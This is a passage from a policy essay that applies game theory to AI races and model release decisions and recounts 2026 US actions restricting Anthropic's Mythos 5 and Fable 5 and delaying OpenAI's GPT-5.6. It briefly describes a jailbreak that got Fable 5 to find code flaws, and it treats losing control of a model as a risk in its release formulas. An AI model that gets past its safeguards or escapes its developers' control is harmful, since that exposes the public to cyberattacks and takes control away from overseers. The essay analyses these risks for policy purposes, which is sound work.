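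Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2, so skill can add at most twice as much to a team's score as abandoning all precautions.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
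| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the chance of disaster in this model because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. But adding rivals can make the race safer when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

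In this model, a state that releases its best system could make the next race more dangerous, because rivals learn how capable the system is and may also catch up by copying it. When all capabilities are public, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. At e = 1, a lead of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If copying cuts the lead to 0.6, the chance doubles to 40%. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

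The least realistic assumption is that the race ends once a developer builds the winning AI. In the game, whether a disaster happens is decided at that point, so the winner cannot avoid it by declining to sell the finished system. Real developers build one model after another and can add precautions between finishing a model and using it widely.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Many people who say that restraint is hopeless have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when the race fits that model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated program. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives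 B. If either accelerates, both lose c because the risk of catastrophe rises. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x, below one half, of getting AGI first.

If the other country is cautious, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. This gain is worth (0.5 − x) × (A − B), where A is the value of winning and B is the value of losing. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is greater than c, the loss from catastrophe. If c is greater, mutual caution is also an equilibrium, and both countries prefer it to mutual acceleration. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 80, or 16. Both countries then race if c is 10, but they could both hold back if c is 25.

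The two countries might still race when the shared loss is 25, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will suffer that loss anyway and may as well accelerate too. This reasoning depends on the questionable assumption that two rushed programs are no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the countries' choices could change if a second rushed program added to the risk.

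In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They start from racing advocates' assumption that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat the strongest armies would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their country's democratic institutions. These risks would make a race much worse for both states than mutual restraint.

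Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11%. With payoffs like these, even very imperfect verification could sustain an agreement. But if each state got only 3 when both held back, p would have to be above 50%.

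Katzke and Futerman also describe a state that builds a system it considers dangerous. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it abstains, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If the United States considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. If an inspection agreement lowered the 20% to 5%, it would hold back, even though the technology would be no safer.

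They are optimistic that states could verify such an agreement, because the necessary data centers are too large to hide and a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI. The second claim is doubtful because companies train commercial models in the same huge data centers, so finding one tells an inspector little about its purpose. Verifying a promise not to use a finished model would be even harder, because internal use may look like ordinary computing from the outside.

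*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, reduces the dispute to one ratio. When the rival pauses, building superintelligence brings a gain W if it goes well and a loss D if the builder loses control, which happens with probability q. Pausing brings zero, so building is worse if q is above W ÷ (W + D). This threshold is 10% if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. One commenter objected that the prize might be as large as the loss, for instance to a leader who hopes that superintelligence will defeat aging. The threshold would then be 50%.

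The post also quotes two skeptics of restraint. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that breaking out of an agreement would be too easy and too tempting. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent here, because a state whose rival secretly builds a well-controlled superintelligence cannot retaliate by suddenly building its own. Both arguments are good reasons to doubt that the states would trust each other enough to reach the better equilibrium, but neither turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, because the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose.

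Repeated contact might help build trust. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, points out that the United States and China can observe each other and respond over many rounds, so each could start by cooperating and then copy the other's moves. Graylin sees the commercial contest as a repeated trust dilemma and the security contest as closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful. In Root's basic game the two countries end up sabotaging each other, and repeated play, sudden AI "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds accumulating shared risks, such as misuse and proliferation.

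Abraham and colleagues explain why repeating the game might not sustain caution. A country can punish cheating only in a later round, and AGI might arrive first and end the game. In their repeated version, caution is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and when cautious development brings higher payoffs in the meantime. Revenue from today's models is one such payoff, but it encourages caution only if careful developers earn more than hasty ones.

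### When self-interest favors a pause

A state with a large lead has less reason to take risks than a state that is behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds this asymmetry into a game between two states that each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause and make it safe. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both states if a racing state wins, and no chance if a pausing state wins. The payoff for a safe win is 1.

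Four quantities determine the result. The capability gap is the leader's head start. The winner's advantage W runs from 0, where a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The harm C from an uncontrolled system can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can do more harm than a safe win does good. Armstrong and colleagues did not allow for losses that large. Technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), measures how loosely a head start predicts who will win.

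A state that expects its rival to pause will pause too if

C ≥ [W ÷ (1 − s)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)] × L − 1

Here s is a racing state's safety level (0.85), and L is the state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. In this formula e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. L matters because a state that will probably win anyway gains little by racing.

Two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each pauses even if the other races. If one state has a head start of 0.2, it would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. This leader pauses, whatever the laggard does, once C passes about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it,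 which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Above 3.6, both states pause.

A pause becomes more likely when winning matters less. If W falls to 0.7, equally capable states can sustain a mutual pause once C passes about 0.8. Greater uncertainty about the technology also helps, because it makes a sprint less likely to decide the race.

The 15% figure is the most fragile input. Roussel and colleagues chose it based on surveys in which AI researchers disagreed widely. If racing carried a 5% risk instead, the minimum C for a mutual pause between equals would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. The assumption that a pause removes all risk is also generous. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, although anyone can check the mathematics with other numbers. Roussel and colleagues would like to add a third option, continuing development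 with more attention to safety. Their game also doesn't let a player build a system and then withhold it.

### Choosing who gets a model first

A developer worried about misuse can choose the order in which people get access. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this choice for an AI model that is good at finding software flaws. It uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the others respond. An AI lab commits to releasing the model to everyone at once, giving it to defenders some weeks before attackers, or withholding it from both. Defenders and attackers then compete over a few newly discoverable flaws in weekly rounds. The lab anticipates how they will behave and picks the policy with the best result for defenders, after subtracting a penalty for each week of delay.

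Defenders must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. Attackers need only find the flaw and write code that exploits it, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. The paper estimates each side's weekly chance of completing each step with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Those estimates imply the following average times for a single flaw, excluding attackers who learn from the patch.

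| Policy | Defenders ship a patch | Attackers have a working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only defenders get it | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Nobody gets it | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Defenders finish first only if they have the better model to themselves for long enough. Giving both sides better AI doesn't let defenders catch up, because it speeds up the attackers' shorter process more than the defenders' longer one and doesn't make users install patches sooner. In the full game, giving defenders early access instead of releasing the model publicly lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation for four successive pairs of models, drawing inputs at random from the range of their estimates. Early access was best in 80 to 95% of the draws.

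The paper's best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, but that number is much less reliable than the general strategy. The paper had no data on losses from delay, so it used a value from the range in which a limited window is the game's best strategy. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, estimated the weekly success rates from benchmark results while playing five expert personas. The game also leaves out rival labs. That may be the most serious omission, because open models follow closed ones so quickly in cyberattack skill that attackers could have a comparable model at about the time a 24-week window closes.

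Landolt and colleagues treat the leading lab as a third party that wants defenders to do well, whereas a state's own agencies may want to attack foreign systems. An embargo in their game denies the AI model to both attackers and defenders, but a state that withholds a model from the public can still use it for attack and defense. Withholding might therefore be worth more to a state than to the lab in the game, particularly if the state gives little weight to damage abroad.

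A state also decides which defenders to help. It could give early access only to its own hospitals and power companies, or include allies in return for something. A state that delays release loses tax revenue and influence, while a company loses sales it may urgently need. Companies might therefore choose a shorter early-access period than the public interest requires, and a government that cares about its citizens' losses could insist on a longer one. The game doesn't model loss of control. A 24-week head start helps defenders patch software, but it doesn't protect people if the model they are using acts against them.

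### Whether a state wants revenue or a lead

Economic models of openness usually assume that the developer wants revenue. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a company that sells an AI model over two periods to a business that builds on it, with a competitor arriving in the second. Openness in the first period makes the AI model easier to build on, but it also helps the competitor. If the first AI model is fully open, the company loses the customer even when it matches the competitor's low fee. Openness in the final period doesn't have this drawback because the company faces no later competition. So a developer that expects to stay in business for many generations of models has more to fear from copying than one making a last sale.

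A model's quality also affects how openly a developer releases it. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), a developer bargains over revenue with a firm that adapts its model to a particular field. With a moderate revenue share, the developer keeps a strong model fully closed. With no revenue to share, it opens the model completely, because doing so improves its reputation without reducing its income. This is consistent with Google's practice of giving away weaker models while selling stronger ones.

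To benefit from a better model, a firm has to sell access to customers who will pay for its advantage over the free alternatives. A government may value the advantage itself. It might believe that the first country to get far enough ahead of all the others could win any economic or military contest that followed. On that view, it is worth giving up revenue to widen the lead.

Suppose that releasing a model would earn 200 units but shorten the country's lead from ten months to six. If the government values each month of lead at 10 units, it gains a net 160 by releasing the model. If it values each month at 60 units, it loses a net 40. The government would therefore withhold the model if it valued a month of lead at more than 50 units, while a firm that counts only its sales would release it in every case.

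The main reply is that a lead may be worth much less. Graylin notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years and argues that AI leads are shorter still. US military approval of a model can take more than 12 months, so a lead of a few months could disappear before the armed forces could use the model. Graylin thinks the advantage will go to whoever deploys AI most effectively across an economy, which favors wide release.

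This reply is persuasive if progress is gradual. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that other states can then keep up and nobody gains a decisive advantage. The reply is less persuasive if AI starts to improve itself very quickly, because a few months' lead could then become much larger. But a rival who expected this would also have the strongest reason to steal the model or attack the data centers, so the state's lead might not be secure.

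Clancy and Naugle (2026) suggest in *AI Sovereignty*, a qualitative model of national competition, that arms races might follow if decision-makers focus on their adversaries' relative AI power. A government also doesn't have a single, stable payoff. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration plays a re-election game every four years, which could lead it to prefer visible economic gains now to a strategic lead later.

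### A release rule

A simple cost-benefit rule can combine these considerations. A state should release a model if

M − K − U − X > Δp × C

M is the market gain, including revenue and influence. K is the loss from rivals' copying, and U is the expected harm from misuse short of catastrophe. X is the value of exclusive use, which the state loses by releasing the model. Δp is the amount by which release raises the probability of a catastrophe such as losing control, and C is the harm from that catastrophe.

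Suppose, purely for illustration, that M is 200, K is 80, U is 40, X is 50 and C is 10,000. Release gains 200 − 80 − 40 − 50 = 30 units, so the break-even point is an added probability of 30 / 10,000, or 0.3 percentage points. The state should release the model if it thinks release adds less than that, and withhold it if more.

The result is sensitive because the net gain is a small difference between large numbers. If the exclusive-use value rises from 50 to 70, the net gain falls from 30 to 10, and the break-even point falls from 0.3 to 0.1 percentage points. At 80 the net gain is zero, and above 80 the state should keep the model even if release adds no risk of catastrophe. A government can therefore have a sound reason to withhold a model it considers fully controllable.

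The rule includes only the risk that release adds. Suppose that using the model internally already carries a 2% chance of catastrophe and that release would raise this to 2.1%. The total expected loss after release is 210 units, but 200 of those come from internal use and would remain if the state withheld the model. Release adds only 10 units, less than the net gain of 30, so the rule favors release. A cautious official who compared the gain with all 210 units might refuse.

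The risk already present in internal use counts only against building or running the system. Suppose internal use is worth 150 units to the state while no one else has the model.

| Choice | Value of internal use | Net gain from release | Expected cost of catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not run the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run it and withhold it | 150 | 0 | 200 | −50 |
| Run it and release it | 150 | 30 | 210 | −30 |

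Turning the model off is the best option here, followed by releasing it and then withholding it. Comparing only release and withholding would therefore miss the best option. If internal use were worth more than 180 units, running the model and releasing it would become the best option. The risk that a system might escape control therefore mainly affects whether to run it, unless release makes escape much more likely.

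Release could increase the risk of losing control by spreading open-weight copies that nobody can recall. It could also help rivals catch up, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a closer race leads to fewer precautions on the next system. The state should include that later danger in Δp even if the released model itself is harmless. Other effects reduce Δp. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, the state's release adds less risk. Withholding could even be the riskier choice if the state used the computing power it saved to run the model more intensively in its own research.

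A state can apply the same rule to each degree of release. Suppose that, in the original example, giving only trusted partners access would bring a net gain of 25 units over complete secrecy, because the state would give up many customers but lose little to copying. Opening the model to all customers would then add only 5 units, so that step would be worthwhile only if it raised the probability of catastrophe by less than 0.05 percentage points. If the state instead compared wide release with complete secrecy, the gain would appear to be 30 units, six times as large.

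Δp is the hardest term to estimate in practice. Nobody knows how to measure a 0.3-percentage-point change in the probability of something that has never happened, and two competent analysts could easily differ by a factor of ten. C is also hard to agree on, because a government may count only its own country's losses, although an uncontrolled system could harm everyone. If worldwide losses were 100,000 units instead of 10,000, the same 30-unit gain would justify an added risk of only 0.03 percentage points. Other countries could then reasonably object to a release that was in the state's own interest, unless they gained enough from the model themselves.

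## What the United States government has promoted and restricted

The US government's decisions since 2025 give some idea of how it weighs markets against risks, though no government publishes the weights it uses. In 2025 officials promoted American AI abroad and measured success by market share. In June 2026 they ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two best models and asked OpenAI to hold back a public launch. The market argument and the loss-of-control argument both depend on why officials acted, so it matters whether officials stated a reason or outsiders inferred it.

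### The campaign to export American AI

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's main AI strategy, presents a nearly pure version of the market argument. According to its introduction, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain both economically and militarily. In the chapter on exports, included in AGORA's archive copy of the plan, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration proposed selling the full American "stack" (chips, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It warned that countries unable to buy from the United States would turn to its rivals.

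In its 2025 plan, the administration left the choice between open and closed release to each developer and did not propose to release any model itself. It praised open-weight models because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and it promised to support them, for instance by making computing power easier for startups to buy. Although it wanted to sell some technology widely, it also called for strong export controls to keep sensitive technology, particularly chips and the equipment for making them, from adversaries.

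On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025). It instructed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose export packages for particular countries. Each package had to include hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and comply with export controls. The government could support the best proposals with loans, loan guarantees, investments and political risk insurance. The order does not require exporters to include their most capable model, so a company could meet the terms with an older model and keep a better one in the United States.

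The program started slowly. The think tank IFP told the Commerce Department that a call for proposals due by October 2025 was months late. IFP also calculated that the two federal agencies likely to finance the exports could lend about $305 billion over six years for all purposes, not just AI. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Government money might make the difference in a close contest in Indonesia or Brazil, but private companies would determine where most American AI went.

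IFP also saw a central conflict in the program, because most countries want American technology without depending on America. It recommended exporting cloud services that American companies operate, partly because the operators can check who their customers are and revoke their access. That control is attractive to Washington but might worry buyers.

### What the market-share targets measured

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, stated the goal plainly at an event in September 2025. "The metric is market share," he said, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He meant the share of the world using American chips, models and applications, and suggested measuring it by counting the tokens that models process. Axios called this aspirational, since Chinese use is particularly hard to measure. Even a perfect count would measure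 volume, not revenue, as OpenRouter's figures illustrate.

On 10 June 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, defended the administration's decision to scrap a Biden-era rule that would have restricted chip exports. Speaking at an Amazon Web Services conference, he said the United States would have won if American technology made up, say, 80% of "global compute" in five years, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Compute is the computing power that runs AI, so this was a target for chips and servers.

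Five weeks later Sacks applied the same 80% figure to American companies' share of the AI market. The Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025) reports that he described failure as a world in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, had 80%, so he was apparently still thinking about hardware.

The United States can meet a target for computing while missing one for models. If a Brazilian bank runs Alibaba's free Qwen model on Nvidia chips, that counts toward the computing target even though the model is Chinese. The United States could therefore pass Sacks's first test without anyone releasing an American frontier model, provided that the world ran its models on American hardware. So the 80% figure is weak evidence that Washington would want its best model on the market.

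Chip sales can even hurt model sales. At the event where Krishnan spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that selling American chips to China was self-defeating because the chips help Chinese companies improve their models. Krishnan replied that the sales deprive Huawei of revenue, which slows its progress. Both effects are plausible, but neither speaker seems to have said how large they are.

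Risk was a small part of this sales pitch. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) reports that Krishnan, at another event that week, dismissed fears of unchecked AI development.

### Mythos and the voluntary review

The first important limit of 2026 came from a company, Anthropic, which restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners in April. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials then briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on an order for reviewing models before release. An early draft would have made the reviews mandatory.

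In May Trump rejected a draft that gave the government 90 days to review each model, most likely because of concern about American competitiveness. The version he signed on 2 June cut the review period to at most 30 days and opened with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation".

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government up to 30 days' access. The developer and the government can then choose trusted partners to receive the model early.

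The 30 days come before the trusted partners get access, and the order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model before its public launch, so the total delay could be much longer than a month. But developers don't have to take part. The order explicitly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, and Just Security points out that a president could not lawfully impose either without statutory authority.

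The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways a dangerous model could go undetected. Its developer might decline to participate, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to reveal the danger. In the report's interpretation, the order's assessments cover both defensive and offensive cyber operations. A spy agency might therefore be able to use its month with a model to look for flaws in foreign systems, which would give the government some of the exclusive-use value described earlier. The order does not list this use among its purposes, and it provides for limits on how agencies use the models.

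### How a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration went much further by requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The requirement applied to foreigners living in the United States and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

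Americans could in theory have kept using both models, but an online service usually does not know its users' citizenship. A credit card or internet address cannot establish it, and an American company with a corporate account may have foreign staff. Anthropic could not sort its users on such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* calls the order tantamount to a blanket ban.

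Commerce could act so quickly because it used an "is-informed" letter. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send one to tell a single company confidentially that a particular export now needs a license. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but they do not have to approve these letters. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that this letter had not gone through interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

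The legal basis for controlling remote access was less certain. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user never receives the underlying technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

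Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce might argue in its defense that access amounts to handing over the technology, because rivals can distill a model by questioning it. The essay counters that programmers can similarly sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not count showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more favorable to the government, finding its authority plausible but the facts murky. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive within two weeks.

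These disputes bear on whether a state would withhold its most capable model because the government did not own the models. A state can withhold a model it built by choosing not to release it, but the US government needed a legal basis for stopping a private company from selling its model, and it may not have found a good one.

Anthropic complied but objected to the evidence. The letter gave no details, and the company believed officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. The technique it had reviewed essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. This had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify them without a jailbreak. It added that no company can currently prevent every jailbreak, so recalling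 any model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all frontier releases.

Anthropic was losing sales, so it had a strong reason to play down the evidence. Its last argument could also support restricting release. If nobody can make safeguards reliable, one could conclude that a model with dangerous skills should go only to trusted partners, as Anthropic had decided with Mythos Preview.

Outside critics focused on the harm to defenders. The security expert Alex Stamos argued for lifting the ban in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. Transformer's essay *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called the shutdown reckless and said the administration had bypassed its own new review process. Landolt and colleagues' case for early access supports part of this criticism, since it gives some reason to restrict Fable 5 but none to take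 Mythos 5 away from the people patching software.

### Official reasons and suspected ones

The reasons Lutnick and Kessler gave both concerned who might get the models. Lutnick wrote in the letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use them, as Reuters reported in a story carried by iTnews as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Kessler told Congress in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model".

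The jailbreak seems to have prompted the letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the administration that people could jailbreak the models for malicious purposes. When a member of Congress asked whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, Kessler would not confirm it and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

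The official reason and the reported trigger are compatible. Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using most of Mythos 5's hacking ability, so a foreign spy who got past them would gain a valuable tool. The order's coverage of every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries, is harder to explain. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule that way. Officials may have expected Chinese and Russian users to open accounts through other countries, but this is a guess.

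Some critics suspected hostility toward Anthropic. The Defense Department had been fighting the company since February and had labeled it a supply chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites this history as one reason to distrust the administration. The center is a progressive think tank that often opposes Trump, but the libertarian Cato Institute had also warned that the government could use the June executive order against companies it was in conflict with.

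Revenge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Two weeks later, the administration asked OpenAI, with which it had no such feud, to limit its model, and it soon let Anthropic's models return. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. If so, the letter was partly a way to enforce a request that the company had turned down, which would be a simpler explanation for its severity.

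### GPT-5.6 and the return of access

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic another letter, which allowed selected trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. According to Anthropic, these were American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a passage recording Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases for these models, cooperation that had been purely voluntary four weeks earlier.

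The letter did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5 became available again first, even though it was the more dangerous model. That order makes more sense if officials were worried about who was using the models than if they were worried mainly about what the models could do, because Mythos 5 had a short list of known users and Fable 5 was open to anyone.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day but released it only to a small group of partners. The company had planned a public launch but changed course at the White House's request, after consultation with the administration's science and cyber offices, according to a Politico report that PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* summarizes. The White House approved each company that got access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports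 that OpenAI described the preview as a short-term step while it helped the administration set up the review process under the June order, and that the company said such government control over access should not become the "long-term default".

This time the administration only had to ask. OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two products overnight, and Kessler made the connection fairly explicit in July. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal".

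Many of the administration's allies disliked the new approach. Sacks, who had left his White House job by then, wrote that the country would deviate from Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the limits "hugely bearish" for investors, who might pay less for AI companies if the government could delay their best products. Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, also criticized the approvals, but thought the Trump administration had dismissed the risks for too long, failed to hire experts and ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

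The limits would also have achieved little if China already had equivalent models. Axios cited two security evaluations that found Chinese systems as good as the best American ones on cyber tasks. That conclusion was probably too strong, because Kimi K3 did poorly in the British and American browser tests in July.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement, which cites a BIS evaluation of the diversion risks that the models "now" presented. News broke on 8 July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, and OpenAI released it to the public that month.

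| Model | Who set the limit | Stated reason | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Skill at finding software flaws | From April; Anthropic later sold Fable 5 to the public |
| Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Use by foreign military intelligence | 14 days for listed partners, 18 days for others whom Anthropic approved |
| Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Use by foreign military intelligence | 18 days |
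| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Time to set up the cyber review process, according to OpenAI | About 12 days until the government cleared a public launch |

Neither of the two common claims predicts these dates well. If the administration had cared about market share above all, it would not have forced a leading American company to switch off a product that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people could use. It would hardly have allowed the models back within three weeks if it had thought them too dangerous for the public. Anthropic lost some sales and trust, but the government gained very little time with exclusive access to the technology, because the eighteen-day ban was short compared with the time open models take to catch up with closed ones.

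Commercial pressure may have caused the quick reversal, since allies, investors and Sacks were all complaining and every week of delay helped Chinese competitors. But the timing also fits Lutnick's explanation that Anthropic's safeguards had improved enough. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed without the government's evaluations.

### The unpublished framework and the bills in Congress

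In early August the administration finished the review framework that the June order had called for. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News) reports that an official confirmed this but gave no details about its contents. The framework was still secret in September, when a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large AI companies had seen the framework by then, while the White House had largely left out open-source developers. A company that knows the rules can design a model to pass the review, so secrecy favors firms that are already ahead.

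Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, called the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in the legal publication Lawfare in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some basic facts that the public lacked, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner bases his case on several government actions together: it cut off one company's models, persuaded another to delay a launch, cleared that launch, and then wrote rules that it would not publish.

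This view extends beyond Trump's opponents on the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post from the technology think tank Foundation for American Innovation, had argued that the June order would work as involuntary preapproval, and saw the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

"Licensing" fairly describes the pressure on companies but overstates the law. Under a true licensing system, releasing a model without permission would itself be illegal. Here a company may still refuse to take part, and the administration would then have to decide whether to use export controls again and risk losing in court. Export controls also suit hosted models better than open ones, which nobody can recall after release. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends that reviewers consider both what a model can do and how its developer plans to release it,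 including whether the developer will publish the weights.

Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute. By early December 2026 its members had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would control:

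- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would allow the government to block a dangerous model but would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. This is the closest to ordinary licensing.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

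The SAFE AI Act could therefore affect models that a company uses internally and never releases, unlike a rule that covers only releases. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

Not all companies oppose such laws. Anthropic proposed in June that the government have standing authority to block frontier releases that fail independent testing, and it supported a blocking power with fair and transparent rules even when protesting the 12 June directive. Sacks still preferred "permissionless innovation" with targeted safeguards, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). In July, Kimi K3 gave him the new argument that a US law would slow American companies and leave Moonshot free to publish.

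### Whether officials cited loss of control

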